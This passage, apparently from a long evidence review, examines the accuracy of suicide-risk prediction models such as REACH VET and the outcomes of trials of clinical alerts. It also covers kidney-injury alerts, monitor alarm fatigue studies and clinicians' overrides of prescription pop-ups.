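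Even a perfect model would have had a PPV below 3%, because the programme flags about 6,276 patients in a month with only 179 suicides. A lower threshold would identify more of the patients who die by suicide, but it would also flag far more patients overall. If the top 5% of scores accounted for 48% of suicides, as in Simon and colleagues' data, staff would have to review about 314,000 veterans a month, and the PPV would fall to about 0.03%.

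The next table shows how much these figures depend on the event, the patients and the share flagged.

| Patients and event | Period | Share flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health visits, attempt (Simon and colleagues) | 90 days | 5% | 43% | 5.4% |
| Mental health visits, suicide (Simon and colleagues) | 90 days | 5% | 48% | 0.26% |
| Veterans leaving psychiatric hospital, suicide (Kessler and colleagues) | 12 months | 5% | 22% | 1.2% |
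| All VHA patients, suicide (Harris and colleagues) | 30 days | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.05% |
| All VHA patients, attempt or suicide (Harris and colleagues) | 30 days | 0.1% | 14.5% | 5.2% |

The REACH VET model predicted attempts and deaths together much better than deaths alone, although its developers had trained it only on deaths. This may be partly because the VHA learns of an attempt only if someone records it. Veterans in frequent contact with services probably have fuller records for the model to use and are more likely to have an attempt recorded.

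The programme was already running in 2018, so it may have prevented some suicides among flagged patients and thereby lowered the measured PPV. Harris and colleagues think this effect was small, because an earlier evaluation found no reduction in deaths. The PPV is also uncertain because there were few deaths, and its 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 0.09%.

### Does a low PPV rule the models out?

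Critics fear that clinicians will respond to false alarms with unwanted or coercive treatment, and that low scores will reassure them about patients who are in danger. Official guidance in England advises against using risk prediction tools for people who have harmed themselves. Spittal and colleagues would instead offer every such patient an assessment of their needs and effective treatment.

*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* argues that a low PPV may not matter if being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits. The data support this for mild responses. The Kaiser model's PPV for attempts is eight times the minimum Ross and colleagues set for offering a safety plan and phone calls, but it is far too low to justify detaining someone.

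Low scores can also be falsely reassuring. Among the veterans leaving psychiatric hospital, the 40% with the lowest scores accounted for nearly 10% of suicides over the following year. Walsh and colleagues suggest that patients with the lowest scores could skip face-to-face screening, which would save clinicians about 50 hours a month if each screen takes one minute, as they assume. But a screen that short may be worth doing even if the chance of finding someone in danger is very small.

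Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different patients in mind. About 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm return for another episode within a year. When risk is that high and a treatment helps, offering it to everyone makes more sense than using a model that would exclude half the people who need it. The VHA can't offer intensive follow-up to six million patients, so it has to select some of them. A model that misses most suicides is then seriously limited, but it harms the patients it doesn't flag only if they receive less care than they would have without it.

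### Comparing models with clinicians

Kessler and colleagues argued in a 2020 paper that critics had not shown the alternative, assessing each patient's needs, to be any better. Clinicians who do this still have to judge the risk, and their judgements are poor predictors. The paper cites an analysis of seven studies in which clinical assessments were only weakly associated with later suicide among patients treated for suicidal behaviour.

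In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment*, Nock and colleagues (2022) followed patients seen for psychiatric problems in an emergency department and compared clinicians' assessments with statistical models. Clinicians' assessments alone had an AUC of 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 within six months. Models that combined health records with patients' answers to a survey could identify two-thirds of the one-month attempts with a PPV of about 30%. The PPV was this high largely because attempts were common in this group. It was only a little more than twice the share of all patients who made an attempt.

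This supports the claim that statistical models can add something to clinical judgement. It is weaker support for software that uses only patients' records, because the best models needed patients to answer questions. Such comparisons are also biased against clinicians. If a doctor correctly judges that a patient is in danger and arranges treatment that prevents an attempt, the judgement is counted as wrong. A model's predictions can't prevent attempts in this way if nobody sees them.

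### Patients whom clinicians would miss

An accurate model could still give clinicians no new information, and records of 27 million US outpatient visits between 2009 and 2017 considerably support this criticism. Among mental health visits scored in the top 2% for risk of a suicide attempt, 99% involved patients with at least one traditional risk factor recorded in the previous year, such as self-harm or a psychiatric hospital stay.

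The overlap was smaller in general medical care and at lower scores. Among general medical visits by people with a mental health diagnosis, the past year's record contained at least one of these warning signs in 90% of visits with scores in the top 2% and 66% of those in the next 3%. The models therefore seem most likely to reveal overlooked patients outside psychiatry, where the Vanderbilt model also worked best.

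Anyone setting an alert threshold faces a trade-off. A high threshold produces the most accurate alerts, but mostly about patients whose history already suggests danger. A lower threshold also catches less obvious cases, but it produces more false alarms.

However, a recorded risk factor doesn't prove that the patient's clinician knew about it. A family doctor may not have read about an emergency visit ten months earlier. Many patients have at least one such factor, and a score can also help a clinician decide which of them to call first. To find out whether alerts identify patients whom clinicians would miss, researchers would have to ask clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the score.

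### Differences between groups of patients

A model that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate for some groups. Psychiatric News (2021) describes research suggesting that models may predict suicide less accurately for Black and for American Indian or Alaskan Native patients. One proposed reason is that people with less access to care have less complete records. If a clinic has never recorded someone's depression or earlier suicide attempt, the model can't take it into account.

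In Vanderbilt's highest-risk group, there was one attempt for every 176 predictions about Black patients and one for every 373 about White patients, so alerts about Black patients would have been correct about twice as often. But only 18 Black patients had a recorded attempt, and these figures don't show what share of attempts the model caught in each group. A model can have a high PPV for a group because it flags only the most obvious cases and misses the rest.

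Veterans who have been in contact with the criminal justice system made up 0.8% of VHA patients but 11.8% of those flagged by REACH VET, even though the model contains no information about arrests or prison. It still missed about 82% of their suicides, an estimate based on only three or four deaths a month. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* tested a version trained only on these veterans. The PPV for attempts and deaths together rose from 11.7% to 12.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and adding predictors suggested by clinicians did not help.

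## What happened when clinicians were alerted

To find out whether alerts help patients, researchers have to compare care with and without an alert, or with two kinds of alert. In most of these studies, alerts changed what clinicians did, at least a little. The evidence that patients' health improved is much weaker, and in one trial alerts may have done harm.

### Pop-ups and icons in neurology clinics

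*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the Vanderbilt model at outpatient neurology clinics. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but these clinics did not routinely ask every patient about it.

When a patient checked in, the model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the computer chose at random between two alerts. The interruptive alert opened a window over the clinician's work. The passive alert showed "elevated suicide risk score" in the patient's summary panel and opened the same window only if the clinician moved the pointer over it. Over six months, the model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), involving 561 patients. The table compares the two groups with similar high-risk patients at the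 same clinics a year earlier.

| | Interruptive alert | Passive alert | Year before, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by high-risk patients | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | Not applicable |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

Clinicians were about 11 times as likely to choose an assessment when the alert interrupted them. The paper gives the rate as 18 times higher, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. The 8% from the year before counts recorded assessments, so it should be compared with the 22%, not the 42%. The interruptive alert nearly tripled the rate of recorded assessments.

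In the other 168 interrupted visits (58%), clinicians did not choose to assess the patient. Their reasons are mostly unknown, because they left only 27 comments across all the interrupted visits. Of the 40 comments from both groups, four called the alert inappropriate for the patient and two mentioned postponing the assessment. In 58 of the 121 interrupted visits where clinicians chose to assess the patient, they left no record of doing so. They may have asked and found nothing worth writing down, or clicked just to close the window.

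Clinicians recorded assessments less often with the passive alert than they had with no alert the year before. The passive-alert figure may be lower because the trial seems to have counted only assessments that began with a click on the alert, while the earlier figure came from a search of all the notes. If so, the trial figures would leave out clinicians who asked about suicide without clicking the alert. Clinicians may also have learned to wait for the pop-up, because the same clinicians received both kinds of alert.

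The trial was also a weak test of alert fatigue, because the 71 clinicians received an average of only about four interruptive alerts each in six months.

The trial could not show whether either alert prevented harm. In the 30 days after the visits, the researchers found no recorded suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions or related emergency visits in either group. Both groups also had some form of alert, so there was no randomised comparison with ordinary care.

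The lack of attempts suggests that the model's estimates were far too high. The average estimate was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. None were recorded after the 596 visits, so the true rate was probably below 0.5%. Other hospitals may have treated an attempt that Vanderbilt didn't record, but they probably didn't treat 19.

### How REACH VET works

REACH VET, the programme for US veterans, does not wait for a patient to arrive for an appointment. Each month, it works as follows:

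1. Software scores everyone who has used VHA care in the past two years. The original model used 61 variables, including recent suicide attempts, prescriptions, emergency visits and diagnoses.
2. The software flags patients with the top 0.1% of scores at each medical facility.
3. A coordinator at the facility sees their names on a dashboard and notifies a suitable mental health or primary care clinician.
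4. The clinician reviews the patient's care and considers changes, such as a safety plan, closer monitoring of stressful events or help with coping.
5. The clinician contacts the veteran to discuss these options and records what was done.

Staff have no script for talking to the veterans. They tell them they are at elevated risk, offer resources and ask what would help, says Matthew Miller, the department's head of suicide prevention, in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). According to GAO, the US Congress's auditor, the VHA found that the model identified veterans whom its other screening had not.

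*Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by department researcher McCarthy, gives the share of flagged patients for whom staff completed each step. The last row combines the share of veterans staff tried to contact with the share of those attempts that succeeded.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
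| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Staff reached the veteran | 32% | 61% | 88% |

These response rates are high for alerts with such a low PPV, which Harris and colleagues put at 0.05% for suicide within a month. The programme makes a named person responsible for each alert, requires staff to record every step and limits the number of patients flagged. Any of these features could explain why clinicians kept responding, though nobody has tested them separately.

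Staff could complete a step without changing care much. Suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying to reach veterans who did not respond. In the programme's first two years, 17% of flagged patients without a recent safety plan received a new one within six months, compared with 13% of similar patients before the programme began.

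### Fewer recorded attempts, but no fewer deaths

The model flags people when their records look worst, sometimes just after a suicide attempt, and many will be doing better six months later even if nobody helps them. This regression to the mean makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading.

In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) tried to remove this effect using the records of 173,313 patients. They measured how each patient's outcomes changed between the six months before entering a risk group and the six months after. They then subtracted the change among patients just below the threshold, whom the programme did not flag, from the change among patients in the top 0.1%. They repeated the calculation for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and subtracted that result too.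 The table shows the calculation for the share of patients with a recorded non-fatal suicide attempt, in percentage points.

| Period | Change in top 0.1% | Change in next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the programme (2017–18) | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Before the programme (2014–15) | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Estimated effect of the programme | | | −2 |

A 7-point fall occurred even when nobody received an alert, so a simple before-and-after study would have overstated REACH VET's effect by including the whole 10-point fall. The researchers estimated that the programme produced a reduction of 2 percentage points, or 5 points after they adjusted for age and sex. The widely repeated claim that the programme reduces attempts by 5% comes from the 5-point figure.

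A real reduction is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and I doubt it is as large as 5 points. Adjusting for age and sex more than doubled the estimate, even though the groups' average ages ranged only from 49 to 53 and all were 92% to 94% male. This suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. The groups' attempt rates were also following slightly different trends before patients entered them. However, clinicians who pay more attention to flagged patients probably record more of their attempts, which would hide some of the benefit.

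Other measures improved slightly. Over six months, the programme was associated with about one extra completed appointment for every three flagged patients and one fewer mental health admission for every 12.

The researchers used death certificates to count suicides, because VHA facilities' own reports include only about one in three suicides among their patients. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients (0.28%) died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 similar patients (0.25%) before the programme. After allowing for changes among patients just below the threshold, the researchers found no significant effect on suicide or on deaths from all causes.

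*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed more patients for up to two years. It reported hazard ratios, which compare death rates over time and would be below 1 if the programme reduced deaths.

| Follow-up | Suicide (95% interval) | Death from any cause (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 (0.83–1.69) | 1.03 (0.93–1.15) |
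| 12 months | 1.25 (0.94–1.67) | 1.04 (0.95–1.13) |
| 24 months | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) | 1.03 (0.95–1.12) |

None of these results differs significantly from 1. But the 24-month interval for suicide includes anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about a quarter. Suicide is so rare that the researchers would have needed around 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year. David Shulkin, who ran the VHA when it began developing the programme, told Government Executive that research had shown it was saving lives, but neither evaluation supports that claim.

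The programme may help people at risk of non-fatal attempts more than those at risk of dying. Dent and colleagues point out that people who die by suicide tend to be older, more often male and in poorer physical health than people who survive an attempt. *SAFEGUARD*, a paper about a similar system for US soldiers, suggests instead that REACH VET's responses are too broad and varied to provide effective treatment. It proposes separate models for different high-risk periods in a soldier's career, each linked to a specific treatment. We can't tell from the available evidence which explanation is right, because McCarthy and colleagues were unable to test the parts of the programme separately. The programme may also prevent some deaths, but too few for these studies to detect.

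### What REACH VET 2.0 changed

The VHA introduced a new model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. Both evaluations cover patients flagged by the original.

An investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organisation, had criticised the original model for neglecting women. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) explains that the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but not to being in any equivalent group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma, which one in three women veterans report to their VA clinicians, compared with one in 50 men. The new model includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and no longer uses race or ethnicity.

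It is also much larger. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, developed on the records of more than seven million veterans. According to this summary, the model finds more cases than the original and performs equitably across demographic groups.

These changes affect which patients are flagged, rather than what clinicians do for them. A better list would give clinicians more people to help. But the evaluations found no drop in deaths among the patients already on the list, and the many suicides the original model missed can't explain that result. If clinicians' response does little to prevent deaths, a more accurate model won't solve the problem.

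### A randomised trial in three health systems

*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger test of whether alerts prevent suicide attempts. The trial covers more than 50 mental health clinics and about 395,000 patients at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners. The trial uses the family of models that Simon and colleagues developed.

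In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the alert and eventually receives it, in a random order. Here, the clinics switch in up to three waves, three to six months apart. Researchers can then compare clinics that have the alert with clinics still waiting for it, and each clinic with its own past. The researchers acknowledge that this is less rigorous than giving the alert to a random half of clinics throughout, but they chose it because the health systems did not want to delay the alert at some clinics longer than necessary.

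The clinics ask patients about suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire. In usual care, a patient who skips the question or denies having such thoughts may receive no further assessment. With the alert, clinicians are expected to carry out a full risk assessment of any patient the model flags, whatever the patient answered, and then decide on treatment as usual. The trial can therefore measure how many at-risk patients the model identifies that the questionnaire misses.

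The main outcome is the rate of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit. The researchers will also count risk assessments, safety plans, follow-up appointments and emergency visits, and test whether any fall in attempts came from patients receiving more care.

The trial could still miss a worthwhile benefit. According to its protocol, it can reliably detect a 1.5-percentage-point difference in attempt rates, but only 0.6% of patients are expected to attempt suicide within 90 days. A rate of 0.6% can't fall by 1.5 points, so the 1.5-point figure makes sense only for flagged patients. If about 6% of their visits are followed by an attempt, as Kline-Simon and colleagues found, the alert would have to prevent about a quarter of those attempts. That is more than the 17% that Ross and colleagues assumed a safety plan and phone calls would prevent.

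The researchers expected enrolment to end in July 2025, so the 180-day follow-up would end in early 2026. A project in Catalonia is at a much earlier stage. In *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care*, López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues (2026) are building a prototype alert for emergency departments, but will leave measuring its effects on clinicians and patients to later studies.

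### Alerts for acute kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms, so doctors often miss it, but a blood test for the waste product creatinine can reveal it. Unlike a suicide-risk alert, a kidney alert reports something that has already happened, and it is nearly always true. Trials of these alerts can therefore show whether alerting doctors improves patients' health when false alarms are rare.

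In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to alerts or usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared when anyone who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It offered to add the diagnosis to the record and linked to a list of suitable tests. Anyone who agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis did not see the alert again for 48 hours. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have acute kidney injury, so the PPV was about 99.8%.

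| Outcome | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded the diagnosis | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Staff ordered a fluid drip within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Patient had a urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Patient saw a kidney specialist within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Patient worsened, had dialysis or died within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Patient died within 14 days, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
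| Patient died within 14 days, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

The alerts slightly changed care but did not improve patients' health overall. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of the 379 patients in the alert group died, compared with 33 of the 386 who received usual care. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the risk of death was still 58% higher with alerts (95% interval 8% to 131%).

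The difference could be due to chance. One this large would rarely arise by chance in a single planned comparison (p = 0.003), but the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died in each group. However, the 8.6% death rate among usual-care patients in the non-teaching hospitals was not unusually low, since the rate there was the same two years before the trial.

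Wilson and colleagues found that too much intravenous fluid did not explain the deaths, nor did medicines, specialist consultations or the type of clinician who received the alert. They also considered alert fatigue, but allowing for the number of other alerts made no difference. They suggest some explanations that the trial did not test. The alerts may have distracted staff from more important care, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued. Larger hospitals may also have had better safeguards against mistakes such as wrong drug doses.

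The researchers called the finding a hypothesis for further study, but they also wrote that the assumption of minimal risk had "proved incorrect". That claim is too strong for a result that depends on a grouping chosen afterwards. The finding is still a good reason to monitor deaths at each hospital when introducing an alert, because the possible harm did not show in the average across all six.

Other studies have mostly found the same gap between changes in care and improvements in health. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, describes an earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania, with about 1,200 patients in each group, in which the alert changed neither doctors' behaviour nor patients' outcomes. A British trial of 24,059 episodes of kidney injury found shorter hospital stays but no fewer deaths. One large before-and-after study reported a fall in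 deaths, from 10.2% to 9.4%, though it could not rule out other improvements in care as the cause.

*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested kidney injury alerts paired with recommended treatment measures in 2,208 hospital patients in China. Staff diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients did no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and less use of some harmful painkillers, but not with fewer deaths.

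### Why more action may not improve health

The kidney trials show that alerts can fail to help for reasons other than low PPV. Nearly every alert was true and staff did respond, but there is no well-proven treatment for acute kidney injury in general. Suicide prevention has somewhat better treatments, but patients must first accept them and, in many clinics, report having suicidal thoughts. According to McCarthy, 72% of screened VHA patients who died by suicide had denied such thoughts on a questionnaire.

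A rough calculation shows how much of an alert's potential benefit can be lost at each step. Suppose that 100 flagged patients would attempt suicide without help, and that clinicians ask 42 of them about suicide, matching the 42% assessed in the interrupted visits at Vanderbilt. If 28% of those 42 disclose suicidal thoughts, about 12 are offered a safety plan and phone calls. If the plan and calls prevent 17% of attempts among those 12, the alert prevents about 2 of the 100 attempts.

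If clinicians reached 88% of the patients, as REACH VET did in 2021, the number of attempts prevented would rise to about 4. If the response rate stayed at 42% but the treatment prevented 53% of attempts, the figure Ross and colleagues used for cognitive behavioural therapy, the number would rise to about 6. The percentages come from different groups of patients, so these totals are only illustrative, but they show how an alert can greatly increase the number of assessments while preventing few attempts, and why a better treatment may help more than a more noticeable alert.

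## What hospital staff do with alarms and pop-ups

Clinicians in Vanderbilt's suicide-alert trial each received about four interruptive alerts in six months, while a single intensive care bed can produce four audible alarms in half an hour. Nurses often take ten minutes or more to respond to an alarm, though they usually respond quickly to the few that need action. It is still uncertain how much of the delay is alarm fatigue and how much is good judgement.

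### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In 31 days, the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. About 85% were silent messages on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed.

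Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the patients' heart traces and other records. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one type of slow heartbeat. UCSF's *Hospital Logs Staggering 2.5 Million Alarms in Just a Month* applies the 88.8% to all 1,154,201 rhythm alarms, but the researchers checked only about 1% of those.

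One patient caused 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. The electrodes on this patient's limbs picked up only a weak signal from the heart, so the monitor kept reporting that the heart had slowed or stopped. The chest electrode picked up a strong signal throughout, but the monitor's software did not use it. Another patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat of 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

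*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* reports that between 9% and 25% of patients account for most alarms on hospital wards. A hospital's overall false alarm figure may therefore reflect a few badly adjusted monitors more than the typical bed.

Many of the true alarms did not matter either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping properly, and guidelines recommend treating it in hospital if it lasts 30 seconds or more. Of 3,861 alarms for it, 502 were true, and 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. A nurse who ignored every alarm of this type would have been right more than 99% of the time, but would have missed all 12 of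 these episodes.

### Filming nurses at work

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They put up to six cameras in each room, covering the child, the monitor and every door and window. They matched the video to the monitor's time-stamped records and measured the time from the start of an alarm until the nurse came in or looked through a window or door. They timed only potentially critical alarms that began when no clinician was in the room.

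The researchers counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and staff intervened or consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have. By this definition, 13% of alarms about the children's condition were actionable in intensive care and 1% on the general ward. For each alarm, they also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same child over the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
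|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

A statistical model fitted to these times estimated that the typical response rose from 2.8 minutes in the lowest group to 8.5 minutes in the highest in intensive care, and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward. But the ward's median was shortest in the highest group. A minority of very slow responses produced the increase there, and because there were only 58 alarms, a few children could account for it. The study was too small to adjust for how ill each child was or how busy each nurse was.

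Bonafide and colleagues then ran a larger study, filming 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 (0.4%) were actionable. The median response time was 10.4 minutes after adjustment for other factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives the differences that the researchers found:

| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
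|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 with more than two patients |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 with more experience |
| Child under the complex care service | 5.3 minutes | 11.1 for other children |
| Earlier alarm for the child had needed action | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 if none had |
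| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 with family present |

Nurses also responded more slowly with each hour of their shift, but the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no detectable difference. The larger study, which allowed for other influences, therefore did not reproduce the first study's main finding.

### Fatigue or good judgement?

Nurses who respond slowly to an alarm may still be paying attention. Most of the pattern in the table is what we would expect if nurses were estimating which child is in danger. A child who has already needed help is more likely to need it again, and a parent at the bedside can call for help. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that the average response to the 50 actionable alarms took less than a minute. Bonafide told HealthDay (2017) that the nurses'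 intuition had been correct. Marjorie Funk, a nursing professor at Yale, pointed out that alarms for serious events sound different, so nurses can finish helping another patient before they answer the other alarms.

The figure for actionable alarms may make the nurses' responses look better than they were, though, because a fast response could itself have made an alarm count as actionable. If a child's oxygen level dips and the nurse arrives at once and helps, the alarm is actionable under the first study's definition. If the nurse takes ten minutes and the child recovers without help, the same alarm could count as non-actionable. Slow responses harmed none of the 100 children, but a sample of that size can't rule out harm to as many as 3% of patients.

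Judgement also can't explain all of the slow responses. Nurses caring for several patients took three times as long to respond as those caring for one, which looks more like a shortage of time. Nurses also slowed down over a shift, which looks like ordinary tiredness. Both could happen even if nurses still trusted the alarms.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. It found that staff kept confirming the most serious alarms quickly even when they were inundated. They took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. The researchers estimated that 100 more alarms an hour would delay confirmation by less than a second for severe alarms and by about 21 seconds for less severe ones. Staff confirmed an alarm by pressing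 a button on the monitor, so these times don't show when they checked the patient. The researchers also couldn't tell which alarms were true.

In interviews, several of the Swedish staff described ignoring alarms when they were busy or when one patient's monitor kept sounding. A doctor said that alarms may also be ignored because the nurse is away and everyone else assumes they are someone else's problem. No one had the job of watching the central screens. Assigning each alarm to a named person, as REACH VET does with its monthly list, might fix that, but more accurate monitors would not.

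There is little other evidence on exposure. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, found only two studies that directly tested whether staff responded more slowly when there were more alarms. One was the first Philadelphia study. In the other, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, nurses on an adult ward took 58 seconds to reach patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to reach those with the fewest. They were no slower when more of the alarms had been false. These results suggest that the number of alarms mattered more than their accuracy on this ward, although a low PPV clearly reduced responses in the laboratory experiments.

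### Where "72% to 99% false" comes from

Articles about alarm fatigue often claim that 72% to 99% of hospital alarms are false. The figure appears in *Alarm Fatigue is Way Too Real (and Scary) For Nurses* and in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Why alarm fatigue is dangerous for nurses and patients*. It goes back to a 2013 review by Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk, which drew the range from separate studies of different units, so it is not an estimate for hospitals as a whole.

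Many of the underlying studies measured something other than whether alarms were false. Paine and colleagues collected 24 observational studies, nearly all from single hospitals, and reported that 74% to 99% of alarms were not actionable, meaning they were either false or true but unimportant. They combined the two categories because the studies measured accuracy in such different ways. The range should start at 64%, because one of the studies found that 36% of alarms on an adult ward were actionable. The top of the range comes from an emergency department where 0.2% of 1,762 alarms were actionable.

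Alarm statistics depend heavily on whether they count non-actionable alarms or false ones. In the first Philadelphia study, 87% of intensive care alarms were non-actionable, but only 24% were false. On the ward, 99% were non-actionable and 61% were false. Better sensors and software can reduce false alarms, but a monitor that correctly reports a harmless dip in oxygen needs a different limit or a longer delay.

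According to AACN's *AJCC Article*, a later review by Ruppel, Funk and Whittemore found that only 5% to 13% of alarms were clinically relevant in most studies, but the studies did not define relevance consistently. HospiMedica's *Majority of ICU Patient Alarms Are Clinically Irrelevant* adds that counts of irrelevant alarms often included inaccurate ones. It is safe to say that most monitor alarms need no action. The claim that "up to 99% are false" is wrong for most hospital units.

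### Deaths after missed alarms

Patients sometimes die because staff miss alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died at a prestigious US hospital in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff on duty remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Nobody knows how common such deaths are. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths, according to ECRI, a patient safety organisation. Reporting was voluntary, and a Joint Commission official told MDedge that hospitals probably reported fewer than 10% of such events. A Food and Drug Administration database lists 566 alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2008, according to MDedge. An expert quoted in KFF Health News' *Got alarm fatigue?* said that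 no database was collecting these accidents systematically.

These counts can't provide a death rate, because they don't include how many patients were monitored or how many alarms staff answered in time. Hospitals are also more likely to report a death than a near miss, so the 80 deaths in 98 reports don't show that missed alarms are usually fatal. Not all of these events were due to fatigue. The contributing factors included missing or inadequate alarm systems and wrong settings, which can keep an alarm from sounding.

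### Overriding pop-ups

Pop-ups in electronic health records provide better evidence than bedside alarms, because the software records whether the clinician followed the advice. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts about prescriptions for outpatients and found that clinicians overrode 53% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half appropriate.

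That average covers large differences between types of alert. When clinicians overrode an allergy warning, they were right 92% of the time, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. When they overrode advice to adjust a prescription for poor kidney function, they were right only 12% of the time. Yet they overrode both types at almost the same rate, nearly four times in five. So you can't tell from an override rate whether clinicians are exercising judgement or clicking without reading.

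Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) judged 82% of alert overrides in intensive care to be appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7% of the appropriate ones. A hospital that looked only at the average rate of harm across all overrides would miss this difference.

Ancker and colleagues linked lower acceptance to more numerous and repetitive reminders rather than to workload. They also followed a newly introduced alert and found no decline in acceptance over time. This fits better with clinicians dismissing alerts that tell them nothing new than with clinicians simply becoming numb to pop-ups, which should have reduced acceptance of the new alert.

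### The Epic sepsis model

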